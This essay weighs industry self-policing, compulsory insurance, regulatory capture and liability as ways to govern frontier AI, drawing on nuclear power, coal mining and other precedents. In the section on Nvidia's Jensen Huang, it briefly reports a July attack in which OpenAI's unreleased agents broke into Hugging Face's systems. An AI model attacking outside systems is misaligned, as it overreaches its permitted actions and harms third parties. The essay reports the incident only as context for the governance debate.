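It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Other things also changed in the same years. Cooper (2012), in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate*, notes that the NRC stepped up enforcement of safety rules after Three Mile Island. Operators also gained experience and learned from the accident about weaknesses in their equipment and training.

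Some of the worst plants also closed. Cooper found that reactors usually retired early because they were no longer profitable, but that a safety problem was the most common reason for reviewing their costs. If unsafe plants are more likely to close, the average safety of the rest rises even if none of them has improved. In the 1990s many states began opening their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running.

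There is better evidence that INPO can tell good plants from bad ones. American Nuclear Insurers sends its own inspectors to each site and adds a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index, so three organisations with different interests broadly agree about which plants are worse. But the agreement doesn't show that a poor INPO rating makes a plant improve. Researchers could test that by checking whether plants with poor ratings improved faster than plants with similar records and better ratings. Outside researchers cannot easily do this because INPO keeps the ratings confidential.

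### Secrecy, Davis-Besse and a deferential regulator

Confidentiality is also the critics' most common complaint. People who live near a reactor can't find out what the industry's experts think of it. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for reports that INPO had given to the NRC voluntarily, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential.

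INPO's defenders reply that people admit mistakes more readily when the admission won't turn up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is plausible, and it would explain how INPO can be so blunt with its members. But secrecy also helps preserve the problem INPO was set up to address. Tirole argues that firms share a reputation because outsiders cannot see their individual records. INPO has those records but doesn't publish them, so the public has to judge the whole industry by its worst accident. If INPO did publish them, a careful utility could prove that it was careful.

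An industry can also want secrecy for its own sake. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear utilities pressured them, and they abruptly settled out of court. Trout cites this as an example of self-policing, but it seems closer to keeping the causes of an accident quiet, which may protect the industry's reputation without making any reactor safer. One compromise is to let the regulator see the evaluations without publishing them, though the public then has to trust the regulator to act on them.

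The most serious failure under INPO's oversight came at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers making repairs there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the high-pressure cooling water. The damage had built up over several years, and INPO's evaluators had not stopped it. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later blamed management's focus on production.

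Defenders of INPO usually reply that the regulator did no better. NRC staff wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until the following February. Afterwards INPO circulated the lessons to all its members and asked them to review their attitudes to safety. Davis-Besse therefore doesn't show that government inspectors are superior. It does count against INPO's supposed special advantage, which is that experienced peers notice poor management before equipment breaks, because those peers had several years to notice it at Davis-Besse.

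Another criticism is that self-policing gives the regulator an excuse to do less. In the mid-1990s, POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had yet to make at a total of at least 62 plants. It found that the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change. It also quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

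POGO's count is weaker evidence against the NRC than it looks, because it doesn't separate cases where the agency gave in from cases where it found a possible danger to be minor and ought to have closed the case without a new rule. The report's evidence about inspectors is harder to dismiss. In 1993 the NRC's own inspector general reported complaints from inspectors that the agency had discouraged them from finding violations, and that those who found them lost rewards or promotions. If INPO depends on the threat of government action, a regulator that relaxes because INPO exists will gradually weaken INPO as well.

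Cooper lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the flaws found in reviews after Three Mile Island and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Three Mile Island came before INPO, so only the later reviews could be evidence against INPO. Fukushima drew attention to earthquake exposure, fire hazards and large stores of spent fuel, and Cooper found that more than 80 percent of American reactors had at least one of these problems. Peer evaluation is not well suited to such problems. A visiting engineer can tell managers to train their crews better, but moving a plant away from a fault line or rebuilding its fuel store costs far more than any utility would spend to please its peers.

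### Which conditions AI shares

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. INPO suits this approach because it depended on several conditions that can be checked for AI one at a time.

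INPO had to bring together several dozen utilities, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Members of a small group can monitor each other more easily, and each has more to lose if the arrangement collapses. However, an American body would have no power over foreign developers, and an accident at one of them could alarm American customers too.

Competition is a much bigger obstacle. In 1979 most utilities were monopolies in their own areas, and state commissions set their prices. A utility could usually recover the cost of safety measures from its customers, and it lost no sales by telling another utility how to prevent a pump failure. AI developers compete for the same customers. Trout notes that investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to win a large share of an enormous market.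 He thinks the race leads companies to neglect research on rare catastrophes, because preventing something customers have never experienced wins few sales. Companies have more reason to improve everyday reliability, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can sell better.

Competition would also make inspections harder. Letting a rival's engineers spend two weeks in an AI laboratory would expose the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Hatz describes a study by Ding of nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and other countries, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information. Companies that compete directly would probably have the same difficulty. They might avoid it by hiring independent inspectors, who would lack some of the inside knowledge that makes peers useful.

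The utilities' experience suggests that self-policing can survive competition. In 1996 the NRC's chair, Shirley Ann Jackson, warned that a more competitive electricity industry might cut spending until safety suffered. INPO continued after electricity markets opened, and plants became more reliable in the years that followed. But FirstEnergy put production ahead of safety at Davis-Besse, which is the kind of behaviour that worried Jackson. Cooperation is also easy for utilities, because they all sell the same product and a well-run reactor does not take customers from its neighbours.

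Nuclear plants are also easy to compare. American utilities run two main types of reactor, which change slowly, so a plant's record over several years is useful evidence of its safety. The utilities also agree on what the worst accident would look like. AI developers use broadly similar methods, but they replace their models every few months, and the science of testing them for dangerous abilities is very new. Experts disagree about which dangers are real. An AI version of INPO could still judge some things that change more slowly, such as how well a company protects its models from theft or whether managers listen to staff who report problems.

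Finally, the utilities faced a regulator that could close their plants. American AI developers don't yet need a licence, so a peer body that found one of them reckless could not report it to anyone with the power to stop it. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, could be a start but is still very far from resembling INPO.

AI developers also face a problem that INPO did not have to solve. Suppose that every developer means well and carefully judges for itself whether a new model is safe to release. If their judgements differ, the most optimistic developer will release first, and it is the one most likely to be wrong. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as the number of developers grows. Peer review would help only if the other companies could delay a release, which is a greater power than INPO has over a reactor.

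### Trout's proposal for an AI insurer

Trout proposes making insurance compulsory to overcome these obstacles. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, so he has a professional interest in the idea, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers fight it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore basic precautions. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall when companies were already taking too little care and insurers have both the means and the motive to correct them.

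Trout thinks the first condition clearly holds for AI catastrophes. He now puts more weight on developers' race for customers, their shared reputation and the overconfidence of founders. In earlier work, he argued that the main reason was that developers can't pay for the damage they might do, since a company that would go bankrupt anyway has nothing more to lose from a larger disaster. But when he compared the leading companies' resources with a liability of $20 billion, he found that the largest could pay it, though many start-ups might not. He also points out that safety research is expensive and that competitors benefit from it without paying.

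Whether the second condition holds depends on how lawmakers design the insurance requirement. Trout describes a bad version in which many AI businesses must each carry around $100 million of insurance against many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. The biggest companies would use captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and are unlikely to tell it to slow down.

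In the version Trout prefers, only the few developers at the frontier have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, such as an AI system that disables critical infrastructure or helps someone make a biological weapon. Each needs at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) don't count. Ordinary insurers would not sell this much cover. Trout's conversations with them suggest that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured, but that the market would fail at much more than $500 million. Even at 10 percent, the premium on $2 billion of cover would be $200 million a year. He believes the leading developers could afford high premiums.

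The shortage of insurers is part of the plan. Developers would have to form their own mutual, as the nuclear utilities did with NEIL. If they couldn't agree, the government could force insurance companies to set up a joint pool, which would charge more. Either would probably have the market to itself, so it could pay for safety research without competitors benefiting from it. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its member companies and would let those companies vote on its board, which comes close to letting competitors vote on each other's conduct.

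The resulting body would resemble INPO but depend on a law that no frontier developer could avoid. Trout's proposal therefore supports using self-policing to write and enforce detailed rules, but offers much less support for using it in place of a binding standard. He presents the requirement as a way to shield cooperation on safety from antitrust law, and argues that it could raise the developers' profits as well as public welfare if it prevented an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island.

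Trout acknowledges that the scheme could fail, because an insurer can save money by helping its customers avoid blame for harm as well as by preventing it. He cites research on cyber insurance that found lawyers hired by insurers had helped to bury damaging information. He therefore wants developers to be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by making sure that normal practice never improved.

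Insurance also works badly when harm is spread thinly over many people, when it appears only decades later, when nobody can prove who caused it, or when criminals change their methods. Insurers also may not be able to tell which AI companies are riskier. Trout concedes this but argues that they could still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or sell to more dangerous sectors. That would discourage some risky activity, though it wouldn't reward a company for being more careful than its rivals.

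Risks that nobody has thought of are the hardest to insure. Insurers coped reasonably well with nuclear accidents because they knew what they were insuring against. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards many stopped covering it, and the price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. If insurers withdrew in the same way under Trout's scheme, developers that lost their cover would have to stop work until the government stepped in or a new insurer appeared.

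## The argument that established firms use safety rules against rivals

Trout's insurance requirement could also shield the largest AI developers from competition. They could afford a premium of $200 million a year, but the prospect of paying it might deter a start-up from building a frontier model. An established firm could therefore welcome the requirement even if it cared nothing about accidents. When a firm backs a rule because it burdens competitors more, economists call the tactic "raising rivals' costs."

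### What an industry can get from the state

The economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He wrote that burdensome rules exist but are exceptions. People now call this idea regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

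Stigler argued that an industry with political influence gains more from having the state keep newcomers out than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes, had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight.

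Stigler's study of truck weight limits deals with something closer to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks did damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station and 7,000 if it served two or more. A truck wears out the road equally in both cases, so the lower limit makes sense only as protection for the railways. Stigler compared the states and found that limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The link with better roads suggests that legislators also wanted to protect the highways.

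Stigler argued that voters tolerate such rules because each rule costs any one voter too little to be worth learning about. The industry has much more at stake and will work to unseat a legislator who refuses it. Firms may still free ride on each other's lobbying, and Stigler could only conjecture that concentrated industries can put more money into a campaign. The same would be true of a concentrated industry that wanted fewer accidents, so the handful of AI companies that lobby for rules could be trying either to hinder rivals or to reduce accidents.

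A ProMarket essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's own evidence also complicates the suspicion that rules favour the largest firms. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so an industry that captures its regulator may still have to share the benefits with them. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent.

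### Sincere campaigners and their commercial allies

The economist Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, described how rules that protect firms can win public support. When he joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected companies to welcome an attempt to get rid of costly ones, but found that some feared he would succeed.

His title refers to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when they addressed something that already worried the public. If he is right, we can't infer that a firm's motives are pure because the danger is real and other campaigners are sincere. A law can still be good when some of its supporters profit from it.

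Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a similar point by the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove to the US government that a new medicine is safe and effective. This requirement may do more good than harm, but large companies can bear its cost much more easily than small ones. Peltzman also argues that many smaller banks left the industry because of the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer.

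A firm can also gain from a law that only requires what it already does. In Yandle's oldest example, thirteenth-century London weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that made all cloth in the kingdom match the dimensions of London cloth, so only weavers elsewhere had to change. An AI company that already tests its models thoroughly is in much the same position when it asks for compulsory testing. But so were the three firms in the five-firm example that kept to a voluntary code, and they wanted a law because it would prevent accidents.

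### How a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why raising competitors' costs may work better than selling at a loss to drive them out. A price war costs the large firm money at once, in return for uncertain profits later. A rule that raises competitors' costs can increase the large firm's profits immediately, even if no competitor closes, and competitors cannot easily undo it. One example in the paper is compulsory product standards, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

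In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and many small competitors decide how much to sell at that price. The dominant firm gains from a rule that raises the price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose that for every extra dollar on the price, customers buy one unit fewer and small firms supply one unit more. If a rule adds $10 to the small firms' cost of making each unit, they would supply 10 units fewer at the old price. Each extra dollar on the price closes two units of that gap, one through higher supply and one through lower demand, so the price has to rise by $5. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. If customers instead bought four units fewer for each extra dollar, the price would rise by only $2.

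Much of the cost of AI safety rules, such as testing a model or writing a safety framework, is fixed, meaning it does not depend on how much the company sells. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that traditional work on raising rivals' costs dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't add to the cost of the next sale, so it raises prices only if it drives competitors out or discourages new ones.

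If complying with a rule costs every developer $50 million a year, the cost is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 10 percent for one with sales of $500 million. Each company in the table is assumed to keep 20 percent of its revenue as profit before paying this cost. The last column shows what happens if the rule exempts companies with revenue below $1 billion.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as share of revenue | Profit without the rule | Profit if the rule covers everyone | Profit with the exemption |
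|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 10% | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| $990 million | 5.1% | $198 million | $148 million | $198 million |
| $1.01 billion | 5.0% | $202 million | $152 million | $152 million |
| $1.25 billion | 4% | $250 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion | $9.95 billion | $9.95 billion |

A safety rule that binds the whole industry could halve the smallest company's profit while reducing the largest company's by half a percent. If that half a percent is $50 million, the large company would need $250 million of extra sales to make up the loss at a 20 percent profit margin. If it has ten small competitors with combined sales of $5 billion, it would only have to win a twentieth of their business.

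Whether a safety rule helps established firms against their rivals depends on what kind of cost it imposes. If a rule required companies to monitor how customers used their models, and this cost each company 1 percent of its revenue, the largest would pay $500 million and the smallest $5 million, and neither would gain an advantage.

### Thresholds and open-weight models

With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and gains a slight advantage over the largest. However, a company with revenue of $990 million would earn less profit if it grew slightly. Its profit would drop from $198 million to $152 million as it crossed the threshold, and it would need $1.24 billion in revenue to earn $198 million again. A fee that rose gradually above the threshold would avoid this. The threshold is most likely to hold back firms that expect to grow slowly, because it will hardly affect the plans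 of a start-up that expects to grow a hundredfold.

Lawmakers can also set the threshold by capability, so that the rule covers any model that can do certain dangerous things. A small company with an unusually capable model would then pay the full $50 million. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can do neither once others have copies. A duty to monitor use might therefore amount to a ban on publishing such models, and it would also protect companies that sell access to closed ones.

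Safety is one reason for the same burden, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights. A fixed capability threshold will cover more open-weight developers over time, as they reach capabilities that only the leading laboratories have today. Lawmakers could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but the newly exempted models would be just as dangerous as before.

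### Coal mines with and without an exemption

American coal mining provides something close to an experiment, because Congress first exempted small mines from a safety law and later ended the exemption. In December 1951 an explosion in a mine at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 men. The law that followed in 1952 regulated ventilation, coal dust and electrical equipment, but only in mines where more than 14 people regularly worked underground.

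Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, compared average shares of bituminous coal output before the law with those from 1956 onward. The exempt mines' share rose from 4.6 to 8.5 percent, while the larger underground mines' share fell from 72 to 61.6 percent. Surface mines, which the law did not cover either, also gained.

Congress ended the exemption in 1966. It passed a much stricter law in 1969, after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The number of underground bituminous mines fell by about 230 a year between 1960 and 1965, then three times as fast, from 6,229 in 1965 to 3,450 in 1969, while the average mine grew from 18 workers to 28. The share of underground output from mines with fewer than ten workers had been rising since 1952, but it fell steadily from 1966.

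Some of the 1969 requirements cost large mines very little. Every working section needed two exits, and the director of the Bureau of Mines told Congress that larger mines generally had several already, while some very small ones would need to add a second. The law also required mines to reduce airborne dust and did not let them give miners respirators instead. Fuess and Loewenstein (1990), in *Further Analysis of the Theory of Economic Regulation*, argue that large producers can make such engineering changes more easily than small ones. Their time-series evidence indicates that the 1969 controls drove out smaller, less safe mines and shifted production towards larger ones. *Safety regulation and firm size* also finds that the law forced some small mines to close.

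Henderson's comparison doesn't adjust for other changes in the industry, such as new machinery, though a steady trend could hardly explain why small mines' position improved under the exemption and worsened afterwards. He also predicted that mines with 10 to 14 workers would become much more common because owners would keep them small to escape the 1952 law. Instead, their share of all underground mines nationally fell slightly, while mines with four workers or fewer multiplied. The coal figures are therefore better evidence that safety rules can shift business to larger firms than that a threshold stops small firms from growing.

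The harm a safety rule does to smaller rivals is weak evidence of why large firms supported it. Henderson suggests that the miners' union and the large unionised companies lobbied for the mine safety laws of 1966 and 1969 because these eliminated small non-union mines. But small mines were also more dangerous, so someone who cared only about miners' lives would also have wanted to end the exemption for small mines. From 1950 to 1965, miners in mines with fewer than ten workers died at about 2.5 times the rate, per hour worked, of those in mines with 20 or more. In the three years after 1966, they died at about 1.5 times the rate.

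The benefits of the 1969 law are less clear. By 1973, deaths per hour worked were less than half the rate Henderson projected from earlier years. He discounts this because miners were spending more of their time on compliance, which he assumes is safer than digging coal. He also found no significant departure from the existing downward trend in deaths per ton. If he is right, large mines gained business from a law that did little to make coal production safer.

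### The charge against AI companies

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarizes the fear of unnamed critics in its own words: "rules written to make AI safer may wind up entrenching the biggest AI companies". It adds that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

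The suspicion extends to rules that companies write themselves. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body to set standards for testing, incident reports and audits, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Some people in the industry worried that the body would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would have little part in setting the standards. Most of those developers would be exempt from the first round of assessments, but the body would decide which models needed assessing, so they could later be bound by standards that their competitors had written.

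OpenAI's reply is that the requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", as its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers who work far from the frontier. He also opposed using frontier rules to restrict open-weight models, and said that regulation should reduce the concentration of power.

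Exempting start-ups far from the frontier answers the charge that OpenAI wants to burden small companies with paperwork, but it is a less convincing answer when it comes to companies just behind the leaders. Those start-ups don't threaten OpenAI's main business, so OpenAI loses nothing if they are exempt. A company about to catch up would come under the rules just as it became a threat. But if a model that close to the frontier is dangerous, exempting it would defeat the purpose of the law.

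### How to tell the two motives apart

If firms worried about accidents and firms trying to hurt their rivals are equally likely to praise a national safety law, an observer can't infer a firm's motive from its praise. Opposition from small competitors is not good evidence of motive either, because they might oppose even a standard that prevents accidents. A firm may also have more than one motive. Its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its investors hope for less competition, and both would tell it to support the same law.

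Whether a firm accepts rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals is better evidence of its motives. A fee of 1 percent on revenue above $1 billion would cost a company with sales of $50 billion $490 million a year and a company with sales of $500 million nothing. A large firm that only wanted to burden its competitors would oppose such a fee. One that feared their accidents might accept it, up to the amount that greater safety was worth to it. In the five-firm example with one large firm, a binding standard saved that firm $72 million a year, so it could have paid almost that much extra and still gained. Refusing to pay more than that would not reveal its motive. Accepting the same cost as everyone else doesn't rule out an anticompetitive motive either, because Salop and Scheffman show that a cost that falls equally on all firms can still raise an industry's profits when newcomers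 cannot easily enter.

Support for exempting small competitors is harder to interpret. It suggests that a firm isn't trying to crush them, but a firm that fears spillover losses has good reason to bind any company that could cause a serious accident, however small. Such a firm would want exemptions to depend on danger, so it would exempt a company with large sales and harmless products but insist on covering a start-up with a dangerous one. A firm trying to hurt its rivals would do the reverse if the harmless company was the stronger competitor. The most informative cases are therefore companies that compete strongly but pose little danger, such as a developer of cheap models that lack dangerous abilities.

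A firm that wants its competitors to be safer needs someone outside the industry to make them comply, but one that only wants to burden them with paperwork can do without strict inspectors, who might find fault with its own work. OpenAI has asked for outside assessment, and Lehane says that industry-written standards should add to federal rules, not replace them. OpenAI's stated position therefore fits the safety explanation better.

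The three AI chiefs' plans differ most on this point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release from the first day, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded body, overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Amodei's version offers stronger enforcement, but an agency that can block releases could also keep out newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. It therefore matters whether Anthropic would let the agency fine it, inspect it without warning and stop its own models, and whether it would still support the agency without a say in choosing the inspectors.

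## The argument for making only the firm at fault pay

A firm can object to a federal agency like the one Amodei wants even if it doesn't plan to be careless or hurt its rivals. If it already tests its products well, it may not see why it should put up with inspectors, reports and delays just because other firms can't be trusted. People who take this view want the law to leave careful firms alone and make any firm that causes harm pay for it.

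In AI, the most prominent person to make a similar argument is Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. In a *New York Times* podcast released on 23 September 2026, he told Ezra Klein that each laboratory is responsible for testing its own models and should release them only when satisfied that they are safe. He also opposed giving AI companies relief from antitrust or product liability law. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones," he said, as quoted in CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. Amodei had called that month for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could work together on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that AI firms wanted shields from liability, but didn't name the firms.

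Huang doesn't accept that competition forces companies to release unsafe products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports his view that they are "companies with agency" and face civil and perhaps criminal liability if they do damage. Earlier in September he had gone further, saying that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. In the podcast he allowed that particular products, such as self-driving taxis, might need more regulation. He also supports outside audits. Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia advirtió que “los laboratorios de IA que no puedan* (2026) reports his estimate that laboratories put about 80 percent of their resources into making models more capable and 20 percent into checking them. He expects that ratio to reverse and the computing power used for evaluations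 to grow as much as tenfold.

Nvidia would sell the chips for those evaluations, and it would lose sales if new rules slowed AI development. It has also just bought Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Huang therefore has commercial reasons for his position, as the AI developers do for theirs.

Klein pointed out that the models in the July attack had not been released, so a promise to release only safe products would not have prevented it. Huang replied that a laboratory whose test goes wrong has to find out why and change its methods. If it has no way to contain its experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". But someone would need the legal power to close a laboratory, and would have to judge whether it could contain its experiments before they did serious damage. That would be similar to licensing nuclear plants, and every laboratory, careful or not,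 would have to admit inspectors.

### Room for better methods

A rule that prescribes safety measures can discourage firms from looking for better ones. Suppose one of the five firms in the earlier example discovers how to reduce its risk by the same amount for 12 million dollars a year instead of 20 million. If the law prescribes the old measures, the firm still has to spend the 20 million. If the firm faces only liability, it can switch at once and save 8 million dollars a year. This matters in AI because developers replace their models every few months, so a test written into law could soon be useless. A regulator can avoid part of the problem by setting a target for risk and letting firms choose how to meet it, but inspectors can't easily tell whether a firm's yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent or 4 percent.

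Liability can also produce more safety than an industry would vote for. In the example, all five firms would oppose a stricter rule that cost each of them another 10 a year and cut each firm's chance of an accident from 1 percent to half a percent. If the firm at fault had to pay for everything, including 2,000 of harm to the public and the 800 that its four competitors lose, an accident would cost it 3,100. The stricter measures would then save it 15.5 a year on average, more than the 10 they cost, so it would adopt them even without a rule.

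In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that two considerations usually favour liability over regulation. Firms tend to know more than officials about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after somebody suffers harm. Five careful firms would have an accident about once in 20 years, whereas inspectors would have to visit all five every year.

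The other two considerations favour regulation. A firm may not have enough money to pay for the harm it does, and it may never face a successful lawsuit, for instance because nobody can prove who caused the harm. Shavell concluded that a society should generally use liability and regulation together, in proportions that depend on the kind of risk.

### How large the charge must be

Precautions cost a firm 20 and lower its yearly chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, so they are worth taking only if an accident would cost the firm at least 667 (20 divided by 0.03). An accident already costs it 300 (100 in direct damage and 200 in lost reputation), so an additional charge of about 367 per accident would be enough to make precautions worthwhile. That charge is less than half of what the firm's competitors lose from the accident, and it would require no paperwork from careful firms.

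Even a careful firm has a 1 percent chance of an accident each year. Under strict liability, which applies whether or not a firm was careless, it would have to pay the 367 if an accident happened. A negligence rule charges only firms that failed to take reasonable care, so it comes closer to making only the firm at fault pay. It would also need a smaller charge, about 275, because a firm that takes care pays nothing. But a court has to work out after an accident what reasonable care would have been.

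Neither rule works on a firm that can't pay. A firm with assets of 500 can't lose more than 500, so under strict liability the precautions save it at most 15 a year and it stays careless. Raising the charge to 5,000 would make no difference. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. A negligence rule helps only slightly, since the firm would still need assets of about 575 before liability could change its behaviour.

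More firms escape this way if lawsuits often fail. If only half of accidents lead to a successful claim, the charge under strict liability has to double to about 733, and only a firm with assets of more than 1,033 would respond.

Firms may also misjudge their own risk. A firm that believes its accidents are a quarter as likely as they are would pay for precautions only if it stood to lose about 2,667 or more. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger.

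Delay also weakens the threat of liability. A careless firm in the example has an accident once in 25 years on average, and the managers who cut its safety budget may have left by then. According to Clubic's *IA dangereuses*, Klein made a related objection to Huang, that legal liability did not prevent the risk-taking that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Defenders of liability could answer that large banks expected governments to rescue them, so they never faced full liability. But a developer whose models ran hospitals and payment systems might also expect a rescue.

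### What competitors can recover

Courts in the United States and Britain seldom make the firm at fault pay for its competitors' losses. They generally refuse damages for financial losses when the accident did not injure the claimant or damage the claimant's property. One reason is that a large accident causes losses for an almost unlimited number of businesses, and the defendant could owe damages to all of them.

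If a competitor sued over the cost of stricter regulation, the defendant could also argue that the cost came from a decision by a legislature or an agency, and that the new rule dealt with a danger at the competitor's own plants. The court would have to reduce any damages to account for customers the competitor had gained. An AI developer that had to comply with a new reporting law because of the attack on Hugging Face would have a much weaker case than Hugging Face, whose own systems were broken into.

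A legislature could address this problem by fining the firm at fault. A fine would give the firm the same reason to take care as damages of the same size, regardless of who received the money. Competitors would suffer fewer accidents, but each accident would still cost them 200 that they could not recover.

The law could also punish carelessness before it led to an accident. In the five-firm example, a penalty of 12 a year would be enough, and even a small firm could pay that. But officials can't find the careless firm without inspecting the careful ones too, and they can't fine it unless it has broken a rule. This system would be much like a binding standard with light inspections for firms with good records.

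### Liability where firms share a reputation

Shared reputation gives firms some reason to be careful even when liability is weak. Baniak and Grajzl modelled shared reputation together with strict liability. In their model, a firm that has an accident owes compensation, but on average it pays less than the full harm because it may go bankrupt, its victims may not sue, or it may win in court. Without a shared reputation, firms would skip any precaution that cost more than the damages they expected to pay, even one that would save the public far more than it cost.

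Baniak and Grajzl find that a shared reputation can make up for this shortfall. In the five-firm example, if an accident harmed no one's reputation, it would take a charge of 567 to make a firm careful. Because the firm also loses 200 through the damage to the industry's reputation, a charge of 367 is enough.

They also find that liability can make firms spend too much on precautions. This may happen when precautions cost more than the harm they prevent and most of the industry's lost business goes to other industries. Suppose an accident costs each of the five firms 500 in reputation, nine tenths of which becomes profit in other industries, and does 100 of harm to the public. Precautions cost a firm 20 a year and save it 18, so it won't take them. If the law makes it compensate the public, they save it 21, so all five firms take them, even though each firm's precautions save society only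 13.5 a year.

Making firms compensate victims in full can therefore penalize them too much when frightened customers already buy far less from the whole industry. For an AI catastrophe, too small a penalty seems more likely, because harm to the public could far exceed a developer's lost sales. Baniak and Grajzl's liability rule also compensates only the victims of an accident, not other firms for the damage to their reputation.

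### How nuclear operators share the bill

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American reactor accidents, makes firms that had no accident pay part of the cost. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the owner of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. This first layer of coverage pays the victims of most accidents in full.

If claims exceed $500 million, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium, a charge that falls due only after an accident. An operator owes at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident and pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With about 95 reactors taking part, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The commission last raised the limits for inflation in 2023, and it can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent for legal costs.

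Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. The table leaves out the surcharge and assumes 95 reactors.

| Harm to the public | Paid by the plant's own insurance | Paid for each reactor in the country | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | nothing |
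| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | nothing |
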